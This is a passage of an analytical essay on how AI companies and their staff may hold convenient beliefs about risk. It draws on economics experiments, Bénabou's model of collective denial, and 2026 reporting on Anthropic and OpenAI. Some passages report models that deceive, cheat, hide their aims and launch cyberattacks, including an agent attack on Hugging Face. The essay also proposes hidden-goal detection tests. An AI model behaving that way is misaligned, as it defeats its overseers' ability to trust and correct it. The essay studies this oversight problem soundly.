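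The excuse was true, and most people underestimated how true it was. The replacement argument can therefore lead to a result that nearly everyone dislikes, even when no one is deceiving themselves.

Falk and colleagues found the same group effect when people chose between €10 for themselves and €15 for a charity that helps children with cancer. Uninvolved spectators and the people choosing had similar beliefs about what others would do, which is further evidence against self-deception. When participants repeated the experiment, those in groups became more selfish, while those deciding alone did not. In another version, people chose in turn, and almost nobody donated after learning that someone before them had taken the money. AI developers also see one another's releases, so the first company to do something risky may make it easier for others to do the same.

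In these experiments the replacement was no worse than the person replaced, but politicians and executives often claim that their own replacements would be worse. When members of parliament wanted to suspend British arms sales to Saudi Arabia in 2016, Boris Johnson replied that other Western countries with fewer scruples would take over the trade. Falk and colleagues suspect that this claim is often only an excuse. They also quote Andrew Fastow, Enron's former chief financial officer, who went to prison for his part in hiding its losses. He said that Enron would have found someone else if he had refused, "but that doesn't excuse it".

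Social norms may limit the excuse. Bartling and Özdemir (2023), in *The limits to moral erosion in markets*, tested whether people act more selfishly when someone else would otherwise take the same opportunity. The 2017 working version reported that people used the excuse when no norm applied, but not when a norm marked the selfish act as immoral. The published version is more cautious, concluding only that the data are consistent with norms having this effect. The mouse experiment does not fit this pattern well, since many people would call gassing a healthy mouse for €10 immoral. Perhaps a norm must be clearer than that to stop people from using the excuse.

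If norms do matter, the excuse that "our rivals are doing it" should work best for whatever AI developers regard as normal business. They have no settled norm against recursive self-improvement, which means using AI to build more powerful AI. When Anthropic's shares began trading in November 2026, more than 100 protesters outside its headquarters demanded a ban on it. If the industry adopted that demand as a norm, the excuse might sound much less convincing, even before any law was passed.

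The studies of mice and markets examined what people do, and *Conveniently Upset* (Di Tella, Perez-Truglia and colleagues, 2015) tested whether people also come to believe the worst of others. One player divided tokens with a recipient, who could accept a side payment that reduced the total. The experimenters let some dividers take more of the recipient's tokens than others could. These dividers took more and were also more likely to believe that the recipient had accepted the side payment, even when they could win a prize for being right.

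This is closer to sincere free-riding, because having more to gain seems to have changed what people believed. A less damning explanation may be that someone who has just been greedy expects others to be greedy too. Either way, an AI company that profits from continuing could end up with too low an opinion of its rivals, and in the five-developer example a drop from 90 to 80 percent was enough to change its decision. But rivals may really be reckless, and the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents gave Anthropic a real reason to worry about its competitors.

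To show that the replacement belief is correct, a developer would need evidence that its rivals could soon reach the same capabilities without its example or published work, that they would refuse to slow down if it did, and that they are less careful. The second point is the hardest to establish without trying a slowdown. Lifland (2026) proposes in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that the United States pause as soon as possible, partly to convince China that it is serious, and then negotiate hard for an international slowdown. He would resume development only if China seemed determined to race regardless. Such a pause would test the belief, but the United States would lose some of its lead if the belief is true.

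According to Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026), Anthropic suggested in June that the world might benefit from a slowdown, provided that its global peers agreed and someone could enforce it. This is some evidence about Anthropic's motives, because a company that only wanted an excuse would have little reason to propose an agreement that would remove that excuse. But the company risks little by making the offer if it doubts that anyone will accept.

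### Confidence in one's own safeguards

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says "I believe it is possible to build AI safely", and adds that if Anthropic came to think otherwise, "we would stop". He argues that the risk depends on how developers train a model, how well they can see what it is doing, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. He therefore rejects the comparison to rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster, and thinks developers can make the risks very small with the right choices.

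Amodei also explains what developers would do with more time. He argues that models in 2023 were too simple for a pause to be useful, and that studying their alignment was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models can deceive, cheat and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers can learn from them how things go wrong. He believes that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

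Amodei wants the industry to slow down because he thinks Anthropic's present safeguards might not be enough for what is coming. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that the company conceded in its prospectus that capabilities may "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" safety measures. Anthropic also warned that models are getting better at hiding their aims, which may reduce its ability to measure their alignment.

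The belief that safety is possible is harder to disprove than the belief that a particular safeguard works. If a filter fails or a model breaks into someone's computer, the company can fix the fault and go on believing that the next model will be safe. Amodei promises to stop without naming a finding that would make him do so. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts, with hardly any argument, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, which is far longer than the American lead over China.

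Developers know their own systems better than anyone else, so their confidence deserves some weight. But engineers who judge their own safeguards are also judging their own competence, and in some of the intelligence-test experiments people gave too little weight to bad news about their own ability. Outsiders don't always get a chance to correct them. City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* cites a *Financial Times* report that Britain's AI Security Institute did not get to examine Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release. A government spokesperson said the institute continued to work closely with Anthropic.

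Good evidence for this belief would come from tests that the safeguards could fail. For example, one team could train models with hidden dangerous aims and mix them with ordinary ones, and another team could try to pick out the dangerous models. If the second team found nearly all of them, and kept doing so as the models became more capable, the company would have good grounds for confidence. It could also write down in advance the success rate below which it would stop.

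### Leading the field in order to make it safer

Amodei's third reason is that a company like Anthropic can "reduce the overall risk from AI" compared with a world in which it did not exist, through a process he calls a race to the top. Other companies can copy the safety techniques that Anthropic publishes, and its reports on risk help the public oversee the industry. When candidates join because of a responsible practice, Amodei also asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says that once a few have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

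Amodei argues that the race to the top works better for the company in the lead because it has more influence over the others. He admits that "being ahead also accelerates the field". Whether Anthropic reduces risk overall depends on which effect is larger.

The belief that leading the field makes everyone safer can excuse more than the other two. Someone who thinks a rival would build the system anyway may still regret building it, but a person who holds this belief can count each new model, and the money that pays for it, as part of their safety effort. They don't need moral licensing, the feeling that a good deed has earned them the right to behave worse, because they see nothing bad in what they are doing. Staff who joined to reduce the risk may find the belief especially attractive.

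The belief that Anthropic's example can change how its rivals behave is also in tension with the replacement argument. If it can, Anthropic is not powerless, and its restraint might influence them too. The two beliefs are compatible if rivals copy practices that require little sacrifice but not those that require a lot. Amodei's plan roughly matches this distinction. Anthropic promised METR's staff their employee-like access without waiting for its rivals, but limits on the pace of development depend on the rest of the industry, partly because agreements between competitors can be legally difficult.

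Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the prospectus as saying that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless it achieves recursive self-improvement. A month before the filing, Amodei had written that developers should pursue recursive self-improvement "very carefully, if at all". On that reading, the company told investors that its business depends on the development its chief executive fears most. But Amodei says that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or large parts of its lead for its mission, which a company using safety purely as an excuse would not do.

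The industry's history gives some reason for doubt. Häggström recounts that DeepMind's founders set out to create superintelligence for everyone's benefit. OpenAI's founders had a similar ideal but distrusted DeepMind, and the founders of Anthropic and xAI distrusted OpenAI. Each group may have been right about the people it distrusted, but together they produced four competitors. Some of Anthropic's former allies now think its presence does harm. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, as saying that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic the company most likely "to get everyone killed".

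To show that its presence reduces risk, Anthropic would need examples of rivals adopting costly safety measures that they would not have adopted without it. It would also need a credible estimate of how much sooner dangerous systems are arriving because it competes. OpenAI proposed shared limits about two months after Amodei called for the industry to slow down, which fits his account. But OpenAI had also just experienced the Hugging Face attack, and might have made the proposal anyway. Access for outside evaluators may be a better test, because Anthropic went first and the practice is easy to recognise. If other developers grant the same access before a law requires it, the race to the top will look more plausible, although the White House has also been urging similar steps.

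## When does denial spread through an organisation or an industry?

Colleagues can correct an executive who holds a convenient belief, unless they come to share it. In collective denial, members of a group ignore the same bad news, and each one's denial makes the others' more likely. This differs from many people making the same mistake because each member would find the truth easier to accept if the others accepted it.

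### Groupthink

The best-known theory of such failures is groupthink, which the psychologist Irving Janis introduced in 1971. Janis argued that members of close-knit groups can want agreement so much that they stop examining their plans critically, especially under stress. His examples included the United States' failure to prepare for the attack on Pearl Harbor and its support for the failed Bay of Pigs landing in Cuba. He listed eight symptoms. Members feel invulnerable, explain away warnings, take their own morality for granted and stereotype their opponents. They also put pressure on dissenters, censor their own doubts and believe that everyone agrees, and some act as "mindguards" who keep bad news from the rest.

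Groupthink theory has held up badly. Esser (1998), in *Alive and well after 25 years*, noted that hundreds of publications had cited it but only tens had tested it, and that an earlier review found mostly partial support. Aldag (2022), in *Groupthink – a monument to truthiness?*, is much harsher, and describes an experiment in which Won-Woo Park tested 23 of the theory's predictions in 2000. Two results matched the predictions, and seven were significantly in the opposite direction. Janis thought groupthink could not occur without close ties between members, but a 1986 study found that people in closer groups censored themselves less and dissented more.

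Janis based his theory of groupthink on case studies of famous disasters, and anyone who searches the records of a disaster will probably find some ignored warnings. Calling an AI company's optimism "groupthink" therefore explains very little.

### How one person's denial can encourage another's

Bénabou borrowed the term "groupthink" in 2013 but proposed a different mechanism. In the model, members are linked only by the effects of their decisions on each other. They have no desire to conform, and they learn nothing from each other's opinions because everyone has seen the same news.

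The model has three periods. In the first, every member gets news about a shared project, such as a plan to build a more powerful AI system. The news is good with probability *q* and bad otherwise. Each member either accepts bad news or denies it by ignoring it, explaining it away or forgetting it. Denial takes effort *m*, which could be the stress of suppressing a worry or the trouble of avoiding certain people.

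In the second period, each member either presses ahead (*e* = 1), at a cost of *c*, or stops (*e* = 0). While they wait for the outcome, they look forward to it or dread it. In the third period, each member receives

*U* = *θ*[*αe* + (1 − *α*)*ē*]

Here *θ* is the value of pressing ahead, which is *H* if the news was good and *L* if it was bad, and *ē* is the share of the other members who press ahead. The number *α* is how much a member's outcome depends on their own choice, so 1 − *α* is how much it depends on everyone else's.

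As in the earlier example about dread, *s* is how strongly people feel future gains and losses while they wait, and *δ* is the weight they give the next period relative to the present one. Bénabou assumes that members who accept bad news will stop, while those who have put it out of their minds will continue.

After bad news, denial changes a member's satisfaction by

*G* = −*m* − *δ*[*c* − (*δ* + *s*)*αL*] + *δsr*[(1 − *α*)*λL* + (*H* − *L*)]

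If *G* is positive, the member denies the news. The first term is the effort of denial. The second is the loss from pressing ahead by mistake, which includes the cost *c* and the member's share of the harm they do. The third is the comfort of expecting *H* instead of *L*.

How much comfort a member gets depends on *r*, their confidence that the news was good. Someone who always accepts bad news can be certain of any good news they remember, so *r* is 1. A habitual denier knows they might have forgotten a warning, so *r* is only *q*. The other members' likelihood of accepting bad news is *λ*, which ranges from 0 if they always deny it to 1 if they always accept it.

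Denial spreads because of the term (1 − *α*)*λL*. When *L* is negative, pressing ahead after bad news harms everyone. Colleagues in denial will press ahead anyway, so a member who faces the truth must also dread the damage they will do, whereas realistic colleagues would stop and leave less to dread. The worse the others make the future, the more tempting it is not to think about it. Bénabou calls this "mutually assured delusion".

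If *L* is positive, the effect reverses. The project is still worth something to the group, so colleagues who ignore a setback and keep working make it less serious for everyone else. That makes the bad news easier for the others to accept, which limits the spread of denial. A team working on a hard safety problem might benefit from a few colleagues who refuse to believe it is hopeless. Bénabou calls this useful optimism "group morale" and keeps "groupthink" for the harmful kind.

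### A worked example

When everyone else is realistic, a member has no reason to switch to denial if

*s* ≤ (*m*/*δ* + *c* − *δαL*) / *H*

When everyone else is in denial, a member has no reason to switch to realism if

*s* ≥ (*m*/*δ* + *c* − *δαL*) / [*αL* + *q*(*H* − *L*)]

The top line of both fractions is the material loss from denying bad news. The bottom line is the net comfort that denial brings for each unit of *s*. For some values of *s*, both realism and denial can sustain themselves if

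(1 − *q*)(*H* − *L*) < (1 − *α*)(−*L*)

Habitual deniers lose some comfort because they don't fully trust their own optimism. If the harm that other people's denial does to each member is large enough relative to this loss, the group can settle into either denial or realism.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that *δ* = 1, *α* = 0.4, *q* = 0.8, *H* = 2, *L* = −2, *c* = 0.2 and *m* = 0.02, in a group of at least three people (in a group of two, the model requires *α* to be at least 0.5). The left side is then 0.8 and the right side 1.2, so both states are possible. Realism can last if *s* is at most 1.02 / 2 = 0.51, and collective denial can last if *s* is at least 1.02 / 2.4 = 0.425.

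At *s* = 0.45, for instance, denial lowers a member's payoff by 1.38, with 0.02 from the effort and 1.36 from the mistake. The comfort it provides is worth 1.26 among realists and 1.44 among deniers, so a member accepts the bad news in the first group and denies it in the second. The same people with the same evidence could therefore end up as realists or as deniers.

The table shows what happens when one number changes at a time.

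| Case | Realism can last up to *s* = | Complete denial can last from *s* = |
|---|---|---|
| The example above | 0.51 | 0.425 |
| Worse news (*L* = −3) | 0.71 | 0.51 |
| Five equal members (*α* = 0.2) | 0.31 | 0.22 |
| A lone actor (*α* = 1) | 1.11 | 1.85 |

A lone actor is the least prone to denial. It bears all the consequences of its own mistakes and has no one else's to dread, so it stays realistic up to a dread level of 1.11. Between 1.11 and 1.85, it denies bad news some of the time. Members of a group of five fall into denial at much lower levels of dread, because most of what happens to them is outside their control.

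Worse news makes denial harder in this example, because a member who presses ahead by mistake now does themselves more harm. Bénabou shows that worse news can also have the opposite effect and frighten a group into denial. This happens when

1/*α* − 1/*q* > *δH* / (*m*/*δ* + *c*)

In the example, the left side is 1.25 and the right side is about 9.1. The condition holds only if the effort of denial, *m*, exceeds 1.4, which is seventy times its assumed value. Even with *m* at 1.5, worsening *L* from −2 to −3 lowers the threshold for collective denial only from 1.042 to 1.036. If denial takes no effort, the model's other assumptions rule out the reverse effect. So on this theory, stronger evidence that AI is dangerous should usually make developers less likely to deny the danger.

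Bénabou expects collective denial mainly in projects that use new and complex technology, usually make a profit but occasionally end in disaster, and are hard for participants to leave. Frontier AI fits most of this description. Its engineers can escape a company's failure by changing jobs, but that would not protect them from an extinction-level catastrophe.

The theory's mathematics is much more developed than its evidence. Bénabou wrote that nobody had yet formally studied motivated belief at the level of a firm or market, and he relied on case studies and official investigations. For example, the board that investigated the 2003 loss of the space shuttle *Columbia* blamed NASA's "optimistic organizational thinking". Enron's employees held on average 58 percent of their company pension savings in its shares. They could have sold at nearly any time, but most never did. They may have been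 in denial, or they may simply have believed what the company told them.

### Why employees may follow their leaders

In the example, every member has the same influence. Bénabou also considers a manager and a group of workers. The workers may lose their jobs if the manager invests recklessly, while the manager loses little if the workers try harder than the project warrants.

Suppose that the 60 percent of an employee's outcome that depended on colleagues now depends on the boss. At *s* = 0.45, the arithmetic is unchanged, so the employee accepts bad news under a realistic boss and denies it under a boss in denial. The boss's outcome hardly depends on the employee, so the boss decides whether to accept the news regardless of what the employee believes. Realism therefore spreads downwards as easily as denial does. In Bénabou's model, the workers' beliefs influence the manager only when both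 sides are partly in denial.

Anthropic's leaders have much more power over their employees' future than their employees have over theirs. Seven founders kept 50.1 percent of the votes when the company listed its shares in November 2026, according to Huxiu's *Anthropic纳斯达克上市* (2026), so the other shareholders can't outvote the founders if the founders vote together.

Amodei also puts a lot of work into shaping what employees think. In Quiroz-Gutierrez's *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei is steering a possible $2 trillion IPO*, he says he spends up to 40 percent of his time on the company's culture and that constant communication keeps its 3,500 employees aligned. ifeng's *Anthropic创始人的“抽象”B面* (2026), a translation of a profile in The Information, describes meetings twice a month at which he talks at length to the whole company about AI, politics and war. It also says he rarely listens to people outside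 his inner circle, and that one investor thought he was more like a religious leader than a chief executive.

But Amodei is not telling his employees that AI is safe. According to the same profile, when a director suggested a publicity campaign about AI's benefits, he refused on the grounds that humanity's survival was at stake. We would expect employees who take their beliefs from him to be alarmed. Some employees are reportedly more alarmed than their executives, which also counts against simple top-down denial.

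Bénabou's mechanism could more plausibly spread the belief that the world is safer with Anthropic at the frontier. If that belief is false, the company is adding to the danger, and one engineer's doubts won't stop it. An engineer who accepts this has to live with dread and perhaps guilt, and believing in the company's strategy removes both. The profile reports that Amodei has long feared that Sam Altman's OpenAI would end up controlling the most powerful AI. Employees who share that fear have another reason to believe in the strategy.

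Employees may also agree with their leader for ordinary reasons. Amodei may have persuaded them with good arguments, or they may have joined because they already agreed with him. Others may only pretend to agree. Bénabou cites a 1993 model by the economist Canice Prendergast in which subordinates slant their reports toward what they think the manager believes, without believing it themselves. Meetings and slogans don't show which of these cases applies. A better test would be whether employees' private forecasts change when a leader changes course but the evidence about AI stays the same.

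### Protecting dissent in advance and punishing it later

In the worked example, denial makes the group worse off. At *s* = 0.45, members of a realistic group get 0 after bad news, because they all stop. Members of a group in denial lose 2.22 by continuing and gain 0.54 from false comfort, for a total of −1.68. After good news, they get 0.36 less than realists, because habitual deniers can't fully enjoy it. Good news is four times as likely as bad, so denial costs each member about 0.62 on average, and each would give up that much beforehand to make sure the group is realistic.

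This gives organisations a reason to protect dissenters in advance. Companies can adopt whistleblower rules or appoint a devil's advocate, and countries can guarantee free speech and an independent press. If people know someone will keep bringing up the bad news, they gain less by trying to forget it.

Attitudes to dissent change once bad news has arrived. A dissenter who speaks up after everyone has committed their money and effort can't save them from the mistake and only spoils their hopes. Colleagues will refuse to listen and may go to some trouble to silence the dissenter. If people mind dread enough (*s* above 1.85 in the example), they would all prefer not to hear the warning even while there is still time to stop. Bénabou calls this "the curse of Cassandra", after the prophet in Greek myth whom nobody believed.

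If everyone expects dissenters to fail, denial becomes more comfortable from the start. A promise to protect dissent is therefore most useful when an organisation makes it early and can't easily withdraw it. An AI company's managers might sincerely welcome criticism while planning a model, then resent the same criticism after spending billions of dollars to train it.

Dissenters in the model are always right, because everyone received the bad news. But real dissenters can be mistaken, and Bénabou acknowledges that colleagues may have reason to suspect their motives, so a company that overrules a worried researcher is not necessarily in denial.

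### When ignorance is contagious

People may also avoid hearing bad news. Bénabou built a second version of the model in which nobody forgets or distorts anything and there is no anticipatory utility, but people prefer to find out later how a risk has turned out. At the start, each person decides whether to find out if the news is good or bad. Those who do can avoid a mistake but have to face the result early.

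Suppose, again with invented numbers, that there is an 80 percent chance of an outcome worth 2 and a 20 percent chance of one worth 0. Someone who doesn't know which is coming will make a mistake in the bad case and lose another 0.5. Their satisfaction with a prospect worth *x* is *x* − 0.05*x*², so bad news lowers their satisfaction more than equally good news raises it. If everyone else is informed, finding out gives this person an average satisfaction of 1.44 and staying ignorant gives 1.39, so they find out.

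Now suppose the others are ignorant, and that their mistakes would take another 3 from this person in the bad case. Finding out is worth 0.75 and staying ignorant is worth 0.86, so the person prefers not to know. The others' ignorance makes the possible bad news so much worse that avoiding one's own mistake no longer makes up for hearing it early.

People in this model only want to put off bad news, whereas the choosers in the game with a hidden payoff want to avoid a duty. Both motives could affect safety testing. A developer that expects its rivals to release untested systems anyway may be less keen to learn how dangerous such systems are. Or it may be keener, if the knowledge would help it protect itself.

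### People who compare their beliefs

An experiment with intelligence tests shows that optimism can spread between people even when nobody's optimism harms anyone else. In *Social Exchange of Motivated Beliefs*, Oprea and Yuksel (2022) gave students a short test and asked how likely they thought it was that they had scored in the top half of their session. Students answered with a slider, which they could adjust for three minutes. The more accurate the slider was at a randomly chosen second, the better their chance of winning $10.

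After 45 seconds, 100 of the students could also see the slider of a partner who had scored in the same half as them, top or bottom. If the two disagreed, they therefore had reason to move toward each other.

Among students in the bottom half, the more pessimistic partner's estimate rose by an average of 17 percentage points, away from the truth, compared with 9 points in the top half. The more optimistic partners did not lower their estimates significantly in either half. Estimates did not drift this way among 60 students who took the test but saw nobody else's slider, or among another 60 who saw a partner's slider but whose group depended on chance instead of intelligence.

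Oprea and Yuksel think students judged their partners to be more accurate when the partners' opinions were flattering. Students could not know how good a partner's judgement was, so they were free to decide that an optimist was well informed and a pessimist was not. Midway through the task, all the students received a message about which half they were in and were told that it was right three times out of four. They responded about equally to good and bad news. On average, the messages brought the pairs' beliefs back toward those of students who had never seen a partner's slider, although the students most influenced by their partners remained somewhat affected.

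This does not test Bénabou's model, in which people learn nothing from one another and denial spreads because it harms others. A direct test would keep the news the same and vary only whether other people's mistakes helped or harmed the participant. If Bénabou is right, then as more of the others fall into denial, participants should become more realistic when those mistakes help them and less realistic when the mistakes harm them.

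The experiment may still describe part of what happens in an AI company. Nobody knows whose judgement about future systems is best, so a worried engineer could easily decide that a confident colleague has understood something they missed. But the students were judging their own intelligence, for at most $10, and saw only a number, whereas engineers can ask each other for reasons. The students also found it harder to dismiss the message when they knew how accurate its source was, which suggests a remedy. A company's staff might find it similarly hard to dismiss forecasters with a published record, though nobody has a record of predicting AI catastrophes.

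### Rival companies and states

Bénabou's model can also describe an industry. Let *e* = 1 mean that a company builds more powerful AI at full speed, and let *L* be the harm of doing so if the technology is dangerous. No company can escape a catastrophe that a rival causes, so *α* is small. In the table, five equal companies fall into collective denial at about half the level of dread needed in the original example. The same reasoning applies to two states, although each would have more control over the outcome than one of five companies.

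In the model, anyone who accepts the bad news will stop out of self-interest, so denial changes what they do. This assumption fits AI badly. A developer may accept that the danger is real and still carry on, because it expects its rivals to carry on or wants to leave the sacrifice to them. If it would carry on whether or not it accepted the danger, its denial does no extra damage and gives its rivals no extra reason to deny the danger themselves.

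In the earlier five-actor example, a selfish actor acting alone makes no safety effort when the probability of danger is 0.10, whether or not it underestimates the danger, so its denial gives the others no reason to deny the danger too. When the probability is 0.30, denial can lead it to give up an effort that would have helped the other four, which leaves them with more to dread.

Beliefs also matter at 0.10 when an agreement is possible, because an actor in denial will refuse a binding rule that would benefit all five. If the rule needs every signature, one refusal leaves the others facing the same danger with no prospect of a rule to reduce it, and they may find it easier to decide that the danger was never serious. Denial by one government could spread to others this way during treaty talks. A government that came to take the danger seriously could also make it easier for others to do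 the same, because a treaty would then seem possible.

Rivals may also treat each other's decisions as evidence. Everyone in Bénabou's model sees the same news, but each AI developer has private test results. A company that sees a competent rival press ahead could reasonably infer that the rival's tests were reassuring. If the rival infers the same about the company, both may become too confident even if neither is avoiding an unpleasant truth.

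Money can also link companies' beliefs. In Bénabou's model of asset markets, investors who ignore bad news produce too much, which drives down the price. The lower price normally discourages others from doing the same. But investors who already own a lot of something they can't sell have more to lose as the price falls, so the truth becomes harder for them to accept. Developers and their backers could be in that position, because they have tied up enormous sums in data centres. They would first be tempted to deny that AI may earn less than they hoped. They would also be tempted to deny its dangers if they expected a serious warning to lead to limits on what they could build or sell.

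## Do hiring and resignations change what AI companies believe about risk?

Hiring and resignations can change the average opinion inside an AI company even if no one changes their mind. If the people most worried about AI resign and less worried people replace them, the average opinion becomes more optimistic without anyone being in denial. This self-selection can also make the staff more worried on average, because some people join AI companies to make the technology safer.

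### How an average moves when nobody changes their mind

Suppose a company has 1,000 staff, of whom 500 put the risk of a catastrophe at 2 percent, 300 at 10 percent and 200 at 40 percent. The average estimate is 12 percent. If 100 of the most worried leave and the company replaces them with people who say 2 percent, the average falls to 8.2 percent. The table compares this with other changes to the same starting staff.

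| Change | Average estimate | Share of staff who say 2% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12% | 50% |
| 100 of the most worried leave, and people at 2% replace them | 8.2% | 60% |
| All 200 of the most worried leave, and people at 2% replace them | 4.4% | 70% |
| 100 more people join, all at 40% | 14.5% | 45% |
| 4,000 more people join, all at 2% | 4% | 90% |

The most worried fifth of the staff account for two thirds of the average, so a few departures among them lower it a lot. Fast growth can lower it as much as resignations do. In the last row, nobody leaves, but growth reduces the worried staff from a fifth of the company to a twenty-fifth.

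Executives make the big decisions, but employees design the tests, write the safety reports and argue with their managers. Sometimes employees' opinions are the evidence. Anthropic, for example, surveyed 16 employees about Claude Opus 4.6, and 16 others might have answered differently.

### Worried people who join anyway

Former employees told Nolan that the group who left OpenAI to start Anthropic did so mainly over safety. Most of Anthropic's early staff came from the AI safety community. In a 2022 memo, Amodei told colleagues there was "a 20 to 30 percent chance" that human-level AI would destroy humanity or permanently stunt it. The Washington Post uncovered the memo, and Slashdot's *Anthropic's Safety-Conscious Corporate Culture Still Envisions Superintelligent AI* (2026) reproduces the passage. More safety researchers left OpenAI in 2024, and Fortune (2024) suggested that a company's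 commitment to safety was becoming a way to attract talent.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025) explained a similar choice in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*. He had spent almost seven years at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, much of it studying how AI might go wrong. He was joining Anthropic to help design Claude's character. He thought AI had a double-digit percentage chance of destroying humanity's entire future, and that he was substantially more worried than the typical Anthropic employee or leader. He also thought that no company had an adequate plan for building superintelligence, and that a wiser world would not let any of them try.

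He joined Anthropic because he thought AI companies can do some useful things that outsiders can't, such as setting an example in how to test for danger, and that Anthropic was unusually likely to do them. He felt worse about the AI industry when he imagined it without Anthropic. But he was not sure that the company does more good than harm, and he did not think his decision depended on that, since someone can do good work inside a harmful institution.

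Carlsmith was more worried than most of his new colleagues, so his arrival should have slightly raised the average level of worry at Anthropic. But among people who think the risk is 40 percent, those who believe Anthropic reduces it have a reason to apply, while those who believe Anthropic increases it will stay away or leave.

In the staffing example, suppose that half of the 200 most worried employees think their company makes the world safer and half think it makes the world more dangerous. The 100 who think it adds to the danger resign, and 100 equally worried people who believe in the company replace them. The average estimate is still 12 percent, so a survey about danger would show no change. But the company no longer has anyone who is both very worried and opposed to its strategy. Self-selection could therefore strengthen the belief that leading the field makes everyone safer, even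 in a company where people talk about extinction every day.

Anthropic has also chosen recruits partly for their outlook. The Post reported that it put even back-office candidates through a "culture interview", which one of its hiring managers described to a candidate as "a bit of an 'are you ready for the cult' interview". Many companies screen for commitment to their mission, and a safety-minded company has good reason to turn away people who don't care about safety. But the interview could also lead Anthropic to reject people who care about safety but doubt the company.

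### What surveys of staff and experts have found

In August 2026 Anthropic asked 1,334 of its staff and 10,980 American adults mostly the same questions. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports that 91 percent of the staff expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39 percent of the public. More than half of the staff, but only 5 percent of American workers, thought AI would be able to do at least 80 percent of their current work by then.

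These findings are about what people expect AI to be able to do, not how dangerous they think it will be. Self-selection could explain them, since people who expect great things from AI are more likely to work on it. Staff may also have learned from experience. Among people who use AI at work, 59 percent of the staff and 26 percent of the public said it cuts the time for a task to a quarter or less. According to a Korean summary of the study, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), the two groups had similar views of what AI can already do, and the researchers attributed the gap in expectations to different experience of the technology. Expectations of rapid progress are also common outside Anthropic. Stanford HAI reports that AI experts expected generative AI to assist with 80 percent of American working hours by 2030, while the public expected 10 percent.

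Sacher and colleagues found that people who expected AI to do more of their own job also expected higher unemployment, and that this link was about equally strong among Anthropic's staff and the public. The staff were not avoiding the conclusion that AI could put people out of work, although people who profit from automation might like to think otherwise. However, admitting that AI may cause unemployment doesn't oblige anyone to stop building it.

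*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* reports how strongly three groups agreed that catastrophic risks from AI are overstated. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), safety researchers averaged 1.57, academics 3.27 and people in industry 3.57. The gap between industry and academia is small enough to be chance, and we would expect a wide one if working for a company made people dismiss the danger. People in industry were also the least inclined to say that safety work wastes time.

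The least worried experts in the survey were also the least familiar with ideas such as instrumental convergence, the prediction that advanced AI systems with very different goals would all seek things like self-preservation. The arguments may persuade people who read them, or it may be that only worried people bother to read them. The survey can't settle which. Only about one in ten of the people invited took part, fewer than twenty of them worked in industry, and most of the few safety researchers came from a single fellowship programme.

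### What people say when they leave

Some of the people who resigned in 2026 had changed their minds about the risk while on the job. Jacob Coxon worked on making models more capable, at OpenAI from 2023 and then at Anthropic from May 2026 until he resigned that September. He told New York Magazine that the work had at first felt much like other mathematical research, but that by the end the models he was about to help train frightened him. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Coxon thought the safety work at both companies was too weak for the pressure on it, though he did not call it fake. He also thought that researchers who saw the hazards carried on because they expected a competitor to move faster if they stopped.

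*为什么顶尖的AI研究员，开始纷纷叛逃自己所在的公司？* (不懂经, 2026) summarises a magazine's interviews with eight people who had left OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. According to this summary, they had known about the risks when they joined, and some had joined because of them, but they later lost trust in the companies and their leaders. Some said that managers listened earnestly and promised changes that never came.

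David Robinson, who led the writing of the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, resigned in October. He wrote in The Atlantic that AI companies are not being "nearly careful enough", according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety practices. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) reports that Robinson was among the company's longest-serving employees after three and a half years, so most of his colleagues had joined after him. With that much growth and turnover, hiring alone could have changed the average opinion at OpenAI a great deal.

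Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon but stayed. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade above 10 percent and said that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, but he believed the company was "trying its best". *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) notes that other key staff also endorsed the warning. Coxon and Hubinger seem to differ less about the danger than about whether to keep working for a company that adds to it. We would expect this if staff self-selected by how much they trusted the company.

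By November the alarm had spread beyond a few named people. For *AI employees sound alarm*, Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen sources familiar with the debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI. They said many employees no longer believed their companies' strongest unreleased models could be released safely, and some thought training should stop altogether. Several employees felt executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might hold back even if doing so harmed the company.

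These reports suggest that daily contact with the most advanced models can make people more afraid, even when they are paid to build them. Axios' *The AI twilight zone* notes that staff work with new models weeks before the public sees them. But we hear much less about people who grow calmer on the job, because they don't resign in protest or call a reporter. The executives may be out of touch because they have more to lose from a slowdown, spend less time with the models, or know about safety plans that their staff don't. Anthropic's growth may also matter. Former employees and others told Nolan that the company, which now has more than 5,000 staff, has at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture.

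### Should the most worried people leave?

In *Bengio: ‘If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies’* (8 October 2026), Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, urged safety-minded staff to quit. He also admitted to a motivated belief of his own. For years he had played down his colleagues' warnings, "believing what I needed to believe", because he couldn't face the idea that his life's work might do harm. He told himself that the danger was remote and that somebody else would fix it in time. When ChatGPT came out, he could no longer believe this.

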